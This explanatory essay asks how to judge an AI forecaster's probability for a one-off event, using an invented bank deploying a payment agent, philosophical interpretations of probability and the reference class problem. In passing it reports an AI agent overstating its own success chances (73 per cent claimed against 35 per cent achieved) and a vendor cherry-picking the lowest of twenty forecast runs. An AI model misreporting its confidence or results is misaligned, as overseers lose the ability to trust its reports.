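# What it means to grade an AI system's probability for a one-off event

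## What is an AI asserting when it gives one event a 3 per cent chance?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 100 per cent to something that may or may not happen. Weather services issue such forecasts daily, insurers use them to set premiums, and AI systems now produce them on request for elections, court cases, rocket launches and the work of other AI systems. These forecasts can often be checked by counting. For example, anyone can take the hundred days on which a forecaster gave rain a 30 per cent chance and count how many were wet.

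Other events happen at most once, so there is nothing to count. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, call the probabilities of such outcomes "individual probabilities" and describe them as "fundamentally unknowable". An example is the chance that a particular woman will die within the next twelve months. Similarly, a one-off event is one that, as described, can occur or fail to occur only once. Rain in Athens tomorrow is a one-off event under that description, even though rain in general is common.

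Probabilities for one-off events are common in public life. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) lists several examples. A software package put the likelihood that a named person would turn violent within months at 26 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a probability of at least 95 per cent that human influence has dominated recent warming. Barack Obama put the odds on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts at "55/45", and Angelina Jolie reported in 2013 that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer. For each example, the statistician Philip Dawid asks what the speaker meant by the number and how anyone could measure its quality.

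### The bank case

In this invented example, a bank plans to let an AI agent (an AI system that acts on its own through software tools) pay its suppliers for 90 days. The bank's main fear is an unauthorised payment above 10,000 dollars. An AI forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance that at least one such payment will occur, and a rival forecaster gives 30 per cent. The bank's risk committee, the overseer in this case, must decide whether to rely on either number.

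These 90 days will happen only once. The bank could run the agent for another 90 days, but by then the staff would know its habits, the list of suppliers would have changed, and the developer might well have replaced the underlying model.

The forecaster and the payment agent may also be the same system. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used one model for both roles. One agent attempted a software repair, and another agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the repair would work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, combined the roles in a single agent, trained to state with each action the probability that its current attempt will succeed. A committee would want to know which arrangement produced its 3 per cent. If the number came from the payment agent, it is a self-assessment,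 and self-assessments can be badly off. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex, a model since superseded, gave finished repairs an average 73 per cent chance of working, but 35 per cent of them worked.

### What the percentage could be a percentage of

People disagree about what a percentage chance measures. Dawid describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York to explain a "30% chance of rain tomorrow". Several thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin pictured a hundred clouds, thirty of them black, and people in Amsterdam tended to think of the amount of water. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day three times out of ten.

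The meteorologists mean a frequency, the share of cases in some group in which the event occurs. Jolie's 87 per cent was also a frequency, although she wrote that her doctors had estimated her own risk and added that the risk differs from woman to woman. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a genetic testing company, which gave carriers of a mutation in either of two genes a risk of "up to 87%" by the age of 70. So the number was the top of a range for a group. Whether it was also Jolie's own risk depends on whether that was the right group to put her in. The bank has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because somebody would first have to decide which earlier deployments resemble this one.

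A second candidate is a propensity, a supposed physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. On this reading, the bank's arrangement of agent, controls and suppliers has a definite tendency to produce a bad payment, and the two forecasters are estimating its size, so at least one of them is wrong. Philosophers dispute whether one-off events have any such tendency.

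Neither reading fits the bin Laden case well. In the spring of 2011 American officials were debating whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, recount that the estimates put to Obama ran from 30 to 95 per cent, and that Obama complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion". Chance no longer played a part, because bin Laden either lived there or did not, but the advisers differed in how strongly they believed that he did. Michael Morell, then deputy director of the CIA, said 60 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this figure made perfectly good sense as a report of what Morell believed, but little sense as the probability that bin Laden was there.

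A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Decision theorists have a standard way of measuring it, which Friedman and Zeckhauser explain with an urn of marbles. Applied to the bank, the method gives the forecaster a choice between two tickets. The first pays a prize if an unauthorised payment above 10,000 dollars occurs within the 90 days. The second pays the same prize if a marble drawn blindly from an urn of 100 is red. A forecaster with a credence of 3 per cent is indifferent between the tickets when the urn holds three red marbles, and prefers the second when it holds four. The rival would prefer the first ticket until the urn held 30 red marbles. The two forecasts therefore mean different things and would lead to different choices, even if the event has no true probability.

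We can fairly assume that a human adviser has a belief to report, but this is less clear for an AI system. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judge it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also describe three ways researchers obtain the numbers: asking the model for a percentage, putting the question to it a hundred times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or reading off the probability it assigns to "True" as its next word. No one has shown that any of these tracks a belief. Asking for a percentage can also give inconsistent results. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce 3 per cent on one occasion and 6 on the next, and the user's settings affect how widely the answers vary.

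The bank can deal with the scatter by specifying in advance which output counts as the forecast, for instance the median of fifty answers to a fixed prompt under fixed settings. It does not have to settle whether the model believes anything, since a number can be useful as a forecast with no belief behind it. Keeling and Street quote a warning from other researchers that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That is less of a worry for a committee that wants to know how often payments go wrong than for someone who wants the model to be honest about its inner state.

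Calibration is agreement, over a set of forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), who led a large forecasting tournament team called the Good Judgment Project, explains in *Edge Master Class 2015* that when a calibrated forecaster gives things a 70 per cent likelihood, they happen 70 per cent of the time. Because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, the bank's 3 per cent cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

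### Why neither outcome makes 3 per cent true or false

Suppose the 90 days pass and every payment was in order. The first forecaster gave this result a 97 per cent chance and the rival gave it 70, so it refutes neither of them. Now suppose that the agent sends 40,000 dollars to a stranger on day 12. The first forecaster looks foolish, but it never ruled out such a payment, and if 3 per cent was the right figure for each of a hundred separate events, about three of them should happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as one of missing labels, because the correct answer to a forecasting question would be a probability and we observe only a single yes or no. A bad payment would still be evidence against the first forecaster's number, since it is ten times as likely on the rival's,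 but that evidence is much weaker than a contradiction.

Likewise, bin Laden's presence in Abbottabad does not show that 95 per cent was the correct reading of the intelligence available that spring, or that 30 per cent was a blunder.

Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent differ from the others because they rule out an outcome. If a forecaster had given the unauthorised payment no chance, a single such payment would prove the forecast wrong. But 90 days without one would not prove it right, because they are also compatible with forecasts of 3 and 30 per cent. Tetlock considers either extreme unreasonable in general, and points out that the walled compound could have housed a paranoid businessman or a different terrorist. Some scoring formulas penalise a mistaken certainty so heavily that no later success makes up for it.

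### The settlement rule

All this assumes that people can tell whether the event happened. Suppose the committee had asked for the probability that "the deployment fails". It is unclear whether that includes the agent being down for an afternoon or paying the right supplier twice. A broad definition makes some failure within 90 days almost certain, while a strict one makes it very unlikely. Without an agreed definition, nobody can grade the forecast. Forecasters who give 3 per cent and 30 per cent may not even disagree, since both numbers could be sensible answers to different questions.

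A forecast needs a settlement rule, written in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi firm could be said to expand when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries its first paying passenger, and these events are months apart. Tetlock calls the standard for a clear question the clairvoyance test. According to the guidelines *'Operationalizable' questions*, a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, because even someone who saw the whole future would have to ask what counts as decline.

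A workable rule for the bank might be that the event has happened if the agent sends any single payment above 10,000 dollars for which the bank's records show no prior approval by an authorised employee. An outside auditor would decide this from the payment log within 30 days of the end of the forecast period. The rule leaves some cases unclear, such as the agent sending two payments of 6,000 dollars to the same stranger, the bank recovering the money within the hour, or the bank switching the agent off on day 40. The committee could reasonably decide each of these either way, but it has to do so beforehand, because afterwards everyone involved will know which decision suits them.

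Careful drafting does not remove the problem entirely. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions with explicit settlement rules, had other AI agents settle them some months later, and paid an expert to check 100 of the results by hand. Three of the 100 had no valid answer. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and for the other two, the source named in the rule did not publish the required figures. That suggests about 4 per cent of such questions have no valid answer, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the past on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. The expert also found one event that the agents had recorded as happening when it had not. One false alarm in a hundred is a good record for most purposes, and the sample is small. But if the forecast events really occur in 3 cases out of 100, one false alarm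 raises the count to 4, so low probabilities need unusually reliable settlement.

Precision has another drawback, which Tetlock describes as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The committee presumably cares whether the agent is safe to use, but it can only settle whether a certain kind of payment exceeded a certain sum. The agent could leak every customer's account details without affecting the event that both forecasters were asked about, and the 3 per cent forecast would score no worse. Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of narrow questions that each bear a little on the broad one. For the bank, that would mean separate forecasts for leaks, duplicate payments and missed invoices, each with its own rule.

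### The number, the method and the conduct

Even when the event is well defined, an overseer grading the forecast could be grading any of several things. Writing about meteorology, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, how well it matches observations, and how much it benefits the people who use it. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another. For an AI forecaster at a bank, it is more useful to divide them slightly differently, into the number, the method that produced it, and the conduct of whoever issued or used it.

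Grading the number means asking whether 3 per cent was the right probability for this bank over these 90 days. The committee would most like to know this, but it cannot find out from one outcome.

The method is everything used to turn a description of the situation into a probability, including the model, the prompt, the documents the model receives and the rule for combining repeated answers. Although the 90 days happen only once, the bank or anyone else can apply the method to hundreds of other events and count how many occur, which makes it possible to check calibration. A good record on those events supports the method, but it supports the 3 per cent only to the extent that this deployment resembles them.

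Conduct means what people did with the number. Suppose the forecaster's vendor ran it twenty times and passed on the lowest answer. That would be a fault even if no payment went astray, and someone could find it in the vendor's logs before the agent had paid any invoices. The temptation to report a more extreme number is ordinary. In the discussion with Tetlock, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 95 per cent and is right has done fine, while one who says 100 per cent and is right becomes the person everybody consults. Overseers can also be at fault. If the committee received both forecasts and put only the 3 per cent in its file, an auditor could object on the first day.

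## Does an event that happens only once have a true probability?

When the committee asks whether 3 per cent was the right probability for these 90 days, it assumes that there was a right one. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. Some would read "3 per cent was right" as a claim about other deployments, others as a claim about the physical set-up at the bank, and others as a claim only about the forecaster.

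### Counting cases

The logician John Venn wrote in 1876, discussing the share of births that are male, that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Philosophers call this view finite frequentism. On this view, the probability of a bad payment in the bank's case is the fraction of some actual group of deployments in which one occurred. If six of 200 deployments had a bad payment, 3 per cent was the right probability, and anybody with the records can confirm it.

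But the bank's deployment is also a group of one, and counted alone it had a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. Likewise, a coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this by its usual name, the problem of the single case. Larger groups help only partly, because a fair coin can still land heads nine times in ten tosses. We would like to say that the frequency was then a misleading guide to the probability, but Venn cannot say so if the two are the same thing.

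Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises turned to infinite series instead. As a coin is tossed more times, the share of heads may approach some value, and they took that limit to be the probability. Nobody can toss a coin forever, so we have to imagine the series. For the bank, "3 per cent was right" now means that if deployments of this kind continued forever, the share with a bad payment would approach 3 per cent. No record could prove or disprove that, because any finite run of results can be the start of a series with any limit. For example, a thousand deployments without a bad payment are logically compatible with a limit of 30 per cent.

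Von Mises accepted that, on this view, a single event has no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's state of health in detail. By the same rule, the committee's question was meaningless, and so were both forecasters' answers. The position is consistent, but Hájek objects that it goes further than von Mises admitted, because a million people are also a finite group and the phrase should have no meaning for them either.

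Most philosophers have given up on frequentism, but Hubert (2020) defends a version of it in *Reviving Frequentism*. He starts from deterministic physics and defines a probability as the long-run frequency that almost all possible starting conditions would produce. This definition suits coins and gases, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive such a frequency for a bank's payment agent. Hubert accepts that some everyday talk of probability needs a different interpretation.

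### Tendencies in the set-up

A bank deciding about one deployment has a practical reason to want probabilities for single cases. Karl Popper wanted them because, in quantum mechanics, a particular radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years, and he thought a theory of probability should explain what that means.

Popper proposed in 1957, and developed in 1959, the idea that probability is a propensity of the conditions that generate a series rather than a feature of the series itself. Suppose a list of a thousand deployments of careless agents, 30 per cent of which went wrong, also includes one carefully controlled deployment. The failure rate in the list is about 30 per cent, but that seems the wrong probability for the careful deployment, because different conditions produced it.

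The philosopher Donald Gillies distinguishes two versions of the idea. In the long-run version, which Popper held at the time, "3 per cent was right" means that the bank's arrangement, if repeated many times, would tend to produce bad payments in about 3 runs out of 100. In the single-case version, defended by Ronald Giere among others, it means that the arrangement had a tendency of strength 3 per cent to produce a bad payment in these particular 90 days. Only the single-case version gives the committee the kind of fact it asked for.

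Rosenthal, writing on Popper, objects that the long-run version presupposes a link between probabilities and frequencies that is not itself probabilistic, and that no such link exists. A fair die can land on six every time, however often we throw it. Saying that the frequency would *very probably* be close to one in six makes the definition circular, because it uses probability to define probability.

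We cannot test a single-case propensity by observation. Neither outcome of the 90 days can rule out a tendency of 3 per cent or of 30. A second run would measure the first run's tendency only if we assume that both runs have the same one, and no outcome could check that assumption. Gillies calls claims about such propensities "metaphysical rather than scientific". Giere compares these propensities to electric charge, which we also know only by its effects. But the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock points out that physicists discovered by experiment that like charges repel, whereas it is difficult to think of an experiment that would show whether propensities add up as probabilities do.

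### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 Paul Humphreys gave a reason to think that propensities do not follow the usual rules of probability. His argument is about conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another.

Suppose that the bank's arrangement has a 3 per cent propensity to produce a bad payment, and that an auditor reviews the log on day 91. The review raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where there was a bad payment and in 2 per cent of cases where there was not. To find the probability of a bad payment given an alarm, imagine 10,000 such deployments. About 300 contain a bad payment, and 270 of those trigger the alarm. Of the 9,700 clean ones, 194 trigger it by mistake. So 270 of the 464 alarms are genuine, and the probability is 58 per cent. In symbols, this is Bayes' theorem:

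P(bad | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.97) ≈ 0.58

If we read the same quantity as a propensity, it is 3 per cent. The alarm comes on day 91 and cannot affect what the agent did on day 12, so the arrangement's tendency to produce a bad payment during the 90 days was the same with or without the alarm. The quantity cannot be both 58 per cent and 3 per cent, so either propensities are not probabilities or they do not work like causes.

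Humphreys's own example is a photon that may reach a half-silvered mirror and may then pass through it. If the photon passed through, it must have reached the mirror, so the inverse probability (that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through) is 100 per cent. Yet passing through cannot have strengthened its earlier tendency to reach the mirror. Humphreys stresses in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* that the photon's behaviour is irreducibly a matter of chance, so hidden causes cannot explain the contradiction.

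Propensity theorists have replies. In *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, Wolfgang Schwarz proposes that each set-up has its own ordinary probability function, with conditional probabilities defined in the standard way. The 58 per cent is then the whole arrangement's tendency to produce both a bad payment and an alarm, divided by its tendency to produce an alarm, so we need not suppose that the alarm caused anything. Mauricio Suárez concedes more, rejecting in *Propensities and pragmatism* the assumption that propensities are probabilities. Suárez's *The Chances of Propensities* treats chances as displays of propensities, somewhat as breaking is a display of fragility.

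Either reply may well work. But on day 91 the committee would want to act on 58 per cent, and that figure measures how worried the committee should be, not the strength of anything that was pushing the agent towards a bad payment.

### Chance, belief and determinism

David Lewis connected the two kinds of probability without defining the objective kind, which philosophers usually call chance. The rule is the Principal Principle, from Lewis (1980), *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. In a simplified form,

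C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

where C is a reasonable person's credence at the start of enquiry and ch(A) is the chance of A. If all you know is that the chance of a bad payment is 3 per cent, you should be 3 per cent confident that there will be one.

Lewis tests the rule on a coin with an off-centre weight, which has landed heads 86 times in 100 tosses and whose duplicates land heads about 90 per cent of the time. If you are still certain that its chance of heads on this toss is 50 per cent, your credence in heads should also be 50 per cent, because the record is evidence about the outcome only by being evidence about the chance. The rule does not apply if you have more direct evidence of the outcome, such as a reliable report of how the coin landed.

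The committee isn't certain what the chance is. If it thought the chance was equally likely to be 3 or 30 per cent, the principle would give it a credence of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.5 per cent, a number that neither forecaster offered. The committee cannot use the principle to narrow down the chance any further. Dawid describes chance as a "universal expert", whose figure everyone should adopt once they learn it, but notes that Lewis gives no guidance on how to work the figure out.

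A one-off event may also have no true probability between 0 and 1. Lewis and Popper both concluded that there are no intermediate chances if the laws of nature and the present state of the world fix everything that will happen. Lewis argued that a coin whose chance of heads is zero or one cannot also have a 50 per cent chance of heads. In a world like that, the bad payment was either certain or impossible from the start, and both forecasters gave the wrong chance. The worry applies directly to AI agents, because their apparently random choices usually come from a program that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

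Even without determinism, chance can be the wrong thing to ask about. Lewis held that the past is no longer chancy, a claim Meacham examines in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*. On that view, the chance of a bad payment is already 0 or 1 on day 91, before the auditor opens the log, but the committee is just as uncertain as it was the night before.

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, disputes that determinism rules out chance. He complains that philosophers have often assumed this without argument, and argues that the laws of sciences other than fundamental physics could be probabilistic even in a deterministic world. If Glynn is right, a bad payment could have a 3 per cent chance of occurring at the level at which auditors describe banks, but not at the level of particles.

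Counting outcomes will not tell the committee which side is correct. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. The weather records of the two worlds would look the same, however long they were kept. Similarly, each of the bank's deployments might run a 3 per cent risk of a bad payment, or most might be safe while a few, scattered at random at a rate of 3 in 100, carry a flaw that makes a bad payment inevitable.

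The two worlds differ in what a better-informed forecaster might achieve. If someone could correctly predict which days would be wet, we would have to give up the flat 50 per cent forecast. Until then, a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is doing as well as anyone we know of, in either world. The same goes for the bank. A forecaster who could spot the flawed deployments would be very useful, and the committee can look for one without having an opinion about determinism.

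### Degrees of belief

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated probability as a person's degree of belief, so they had no need to look for it in the world. De Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally ready to buy or sell a bet on it. A forecaster with a credence of 3 per cent would buy or sell, for 3 dollars, a ticket worth 100 dollars if there is a bad payment. On this view, calling the 3 per cent right means, at most, that the forecaster reported this price honestly.

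Ramsey and de Finetti thought a forecaster's probabilities had to be consistent with one another. Suppose the forecaster gives 3 per cent to a bad payment during the 90 days, but 2 per cent to the first one coming in the first 45 days and 2 per cent to its coming in the last 45. A bettor could buy a ticket on the whole period from the forecaster for 3 dollars and sell the forecaster a ticket on each half for 2 dollars, gaining 1 dollar. If a bad payment occurs, the forecaster owes 100 dollars on the first ticket and collects 100 on one of the others. If none occurs, no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps the dollar either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Forecasters whose prices obey the rules of probability cannot be caught this way, and de Finetti called such prices coherent.

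Coherence constrains very little beyond how a forecaster's numbers fit together. The first forecaster can give 3 per cent to a bad payment and 97 to none, and divide the 3 among the weeks so that everything adds up, and the rival can do the same with 30 and 70. No bettor can make a Dutch book against either forecaster alone. A bettor who deals with both could buy the ticket from the first for 3 dollars, sell one like it to the rival for 30, and keep 27 dollars whatever the agent does, but this shows only that the forecasters disagree. Hájek remarks that the view allows states of mind we would normally call crazy, and that it has no equivalent of truth for telling good credences from bad ones.

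De Finetti had a partial answer, which works when there are many similar events. If you regard a long series of deployments as interchangeable, the order of the good and bad ones makes no difference to the probability you give the series. Dawid explains de Finetti's theorem that you must then be certain that the share of bad ones would settle at some limit, and that you would adopt this limit as your probability for each deployment if you learned it. Two people who both see the series this way, and who have not ruled out any limit in advance, will come to give similar probabilities after a long enough record. But treating the cases as interchangeable depends on not knowing relevant differences between them. In Dawid's example, you treat the exam results of a class of students as interchangeable until you learn that one of them, Karl, is particularly bright. After that, the class's failure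 rate is no longer your probability that Karl will fail. A bank usually knows something particular about its own deployment, so it has to decide which earlier cases to compare it with.

Ramsey offered another standard, which grades a rule for forming opinions that people use repeatedly rather than an opinion about a single case. If someone habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, Ramsey thought the best degree of confidence for that habit is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

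### Numbers that come from a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, bases an account of probability on a similar idea. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method with two parts. The first is a way of making an abstraction, x, a simplified description that keeps only some facts about the situation. The second is a choice of predictor, a function p that takes the abstraction and an event A and returns a number, p(x, A). In the bank case, x might be a file listing the agent's permissions, the payment controls and the results of earlier tests, and p might be an AI model with a fixed prompt. Changing the file or the model may change the number even if nothing at the bank has changed.

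Höltgen extends this even to casinos, where probabilities seem most objective. Giving every face of a die the same probability means ignoring everything except its symmetry. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than reasoning from symmetry allows, and used it in casinos. In Höltgen's view, the equal probabilities given to the numbers on a roulette wheel come from a method that ignores how the particular ball is moving, and are not simply a property of the wheel.

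Such numbers are useful, according to Höltgen, when they are calibrated on the sets of events we care about. The definition needs no infinite series:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Each p is a forecast, and each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecasts are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose a banking group runs 100 deployments, each with a 3 per cent forecast of failure, and loses 50,000 dollars per failure. If the forecasts are calibrated, it can set aside 150,000 dollars without knowing which three will fail. This works only because each failure costs the same. If one of the deployments handled payments of 5 million dollars, the group would need to know whether that one was among the three. Höltgen therefore asks for calibration within each set of events that matter equally.

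A single forecast of 3 per cent cannot be calibrated, but Höltgen, unlike von Mises, thinks it still has meaning. Dawid asked whether Angelina Jolie was right to treat the figure of 87 per cent as her own risk of cancer. Höltgen answers that she was, provided we understand that doctors constructed the figure rather than discovered it. On this view, calling the 3 per cent forecast right could mean only that it came from a method that performs well on the events that matter to the bank.

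A propensity theorist can reply that the fact that people construct their estimates does not show that there is nothing to estimate. We also construct temperature scales and thermometers, and different thermometers give different readings, but few of us conclude that rooms have no temperature. Höltgen expects a method that was calibrated in the past to stay calibrated on similar events, and acknowledges that this assumes the future will resemble the past. Propensity theorists think the future does resemble the past because dice and radium atoms have stable tendencies, and that good methods track these tendencies.

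Höltgen responds that quantum mechanics does not require indeterminism, since some interpretations of it are deterministic. Even if true quantum probabilities existed, nobody could calculate one for a coin toss, let alone for a bank. I find the thermometer reply persuasive up to a point, because usefulness alone cannot show that true probabilities do not exist. But we cannot check a single-case propensity the way we can check a thermometer against others in the same room.

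An overseer has a problem when someone makes only a few decisions with very high stakes, because, as Höltgen concedes, calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for. A good past record still gives some reason, perhaps a slight one, to rely on the next forecast, but Höltgen suggests more caution in such cases than in everyday ones.

### What the committee can do anyway

The committee needs to choose between the forecasts only if the choice would change its decision. Suppose that having an employee approve every payment over the 90 days would cost 2,000 dollars and would prevent a 100,000-dollar loss from a bad payment. If the committee cares only about average cost, approval is worth paying for whenever the probability of a bad payment is above 2 per cent. Both forecasts are above that, so the committee can order the checks without settling the disagreement. If the checks cost 10,000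 dollars, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, which lies between the two forecasts, and the committee has to choose.

To choose between the forecasts, the committee can ask what each forecaster knew. Dawid's simplest case for deferring to someone is when that person started with the same opinions as you and has since seen more evidence. If the two forecasters reason alike but only the rival read a report of an attempted fraud at another bank, the committee should move towards 30 per cent. This reasoning doesn't justify averaging the two numbers. Dawid notes that the right way to combine experts' probabilities depends on how much of their information they share, and that even when they all give the same figure, the best combined probability may be different.

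If both forecasters worked from the same file, their probabilities must differ because of how each turned it into a number. One deployment will not show which did this better, but a larger set of cases might. Roth and colleagues prove that when two models disagree substantially about many cases, there is a large group of cases on which their average predictions also differ. The outcomes in that group must then be evidence against at least one of the models. So the committee can ask both forecasters for probabilities on other deployments now, while it waits for the outcome of this one.

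Whoever records a forecast can also avoid an argument about whether a risk of "3 per cent" exists by recording how the model produced the number. A frequentist, a believer in propensities and de Finetti could all accept the statement "This model, given these documents and this settlement rule, returned 3 per cent on 1 March". An auditor can also see from it exactly which method to test.

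## Which earlier cases should the event be compared with?

An obvious way to choose between 3 and 30 per cent is to look up how often earlier deployments went wrong. Suppose the committee finds records of the first 90 days of use for 58 AI agents. The agents fall into three groups that do not overlap.

| Earlier deployments | Failures | Failure rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents from the same developer | 2 of 40 | 5% | 0.6–17% |
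| Other developers' agents with permission to make payments | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5–57% |
| Other agents at this bank | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0–46% |

The last column shows roughly which underlying failure rates are consistent with the count. Only the 12 agents in the middle row could make payments, so the committee loosened the event to find enough cases, and it counts any unauthorised action costing more than 10,000 dollars as a failure.

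The new deployment shares a feature with each of the three groups, since it comes from this developer, can make payments and will run at this bank. A group whose frequency is used as an estimate for one case is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. This problem may be the only reason the two forecasters disagree, since the first could have started from the developer's record and the rival from that of payment agents.

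A class that matched the committee's deployment in every respect would contain no earlier cases, because none of this developer's earlier agents could make payments. Even the six agents at the bank are too few to be much use. If each had a 30 per cent chance of failing, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance that none of the six failed. It would take about 100 deployments without a failure to cast doubt on a risk as low as 3 per cent.

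The rates for two broad classes usually do not determine the rate for cases that belong to both. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and 10 paid for. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the chance that he did not pay is 99, 10 or 33 per cent, depending on whether he is compared with all attendees, scouts or Canadians. These particular numbers happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one payer must be in both groups, and only Alfred is. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not settle whether he did, just as they do not settle the question for the bank.

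### Why another interpretation of probability does not help

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not just frequentism, which identifies probabilities with frequencies in a class. The classical interpretation takes the probability to be the share of equally possible cases in which the event occurs, but somebody has to decide how to divide up the cases. If the only two are "bad payment" and "no bad payment", the probability is 50 per cent. On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, and the evidence "this developer built it" gives a different probability from "it can make payments". Someone who interprets probabilities as long-run propensities has to say which features of the bank's arrangement must stay the same for a second run to count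 as a repetition.

De Finetti's view avoids the problem because it lets a forecaster hold any credence consistent with their other credences. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. They leave it unclear why anyone should rely on probabilities when making decisions. If we add a rule that credences should follow known frequencies, we again have to say which frequencies.

Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemic one. The metaphysical problem is that an event seems to have no single probability, only a different one for each way of classifying it. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B in terms of unconditional probabilities:

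P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability. On this view, the chance of failure given this developer can be 5 per cent while the chance given payment permissions is 25 per cent, without contradiction, because these are answers to different questions. If someone asks for the probability of failure without saying "given what", the question is incomplete.

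Hájek concedes that the epistemic problem of which of these numbers to act on remains. The committee knows both facts about the agent and must decide whether to approve the deployment. Höltgen adds that even a complete description does not determine the number. Two life insurers can agree that a man is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis and still use different mortality tables.

### Choosing the narrowest class

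Hans Reichenbach advised comparing an event with the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. In *Objective Probability* (2013), the philosopher Henry Kyburg turns a version of this advice into a procedure. He observes that every event is unique but also belongs to kinds of events. Nobody can repeat a particular coin toss, but we still say that it had a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Similarly, if we want to know whether our friend Sam will be home tonight, we usually know something about how often Sam goes out on weeknights. Kyburg warns against treating the many details of Sam's life as "an excuse for guessing wildly".

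In its simplest form, the procedure lists every class that we know the case belongs to and for which we know a frequency. When two classes have different frequencies, we keep only the narrower class if it lies inside the other, and delete both if neither lies inside the other. For the bank, the three rates are 5, 25 and 0 per cent, and none of the classes contains another, so we delete all three.

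Kyburg therefore allows approximate frequencies, stated as intervals. Two intervals conflict only if neither lies inside the other. This helps when a small class gives a wide interval and a larger class gives a narrow one inside it. The developer's interval of 0.6 to 17 per cent lies inside the bank's, 0 to 46 per cent, so they no longer conflict. But the interval for payment agents, 5 to 57 per cent, conflicts with both, so all three drop out again, leaving only the interval that holds for any class, 0 to 100 per cent.

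Kyburg notes that a fuller definition has two further ways to excuse a conflict, but the simple version still describes the bank's position accurately. The records conflict, and the committee cannot tell from the counts which to prefer. It might reasonably use what it knows about how the failure would happen to decide that payment permissions matter more than who built the agent, since an agent cannot misdirect money it has no access to.

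### Using a statistical model instead

Modern forecasters seldom pick one class. They fit a model that combines many features. Suppose that 10 per cent of all known agent releases failed, which is odds of 1 to 9. Among payment agents the odds are 1 to 3, three times as high. Among this developer's agents they are 1 to 19, about half as high. A simple model multiplies the factors:

(1/9) × 3 × (9/19) = 3/19

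Odds of 3 to 19 give the committee a probability of about 14 per cent for a payment agent from this developer, although no such agent has ever run. To get this number, the committee assumed, among other things, that payment permissions raise the odds as much for this developer's agents as for anyone else's. That could easily be wrong if this developer has never had to secure payments before, and the records contain no case that would reveal the error.

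The philosopher Oliver Buchholz argues that neural networks can sometimes escape the reference class problem, because they can learn from many features without overfitting (mistaking accidents of the data for patterns). Roth and Tolbert disagree, arguing that training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically, and they point out that equally accurate neural networks often give different predictions for the same person. Höltgen denies that models are only groupings, since a weather simulation may never receive the same measurements twice and can still be calibrated. Höltgen seems right about how such models work, but this does not help a committee choose between two models with equally good records when one gives 3 per cent and the other 30.

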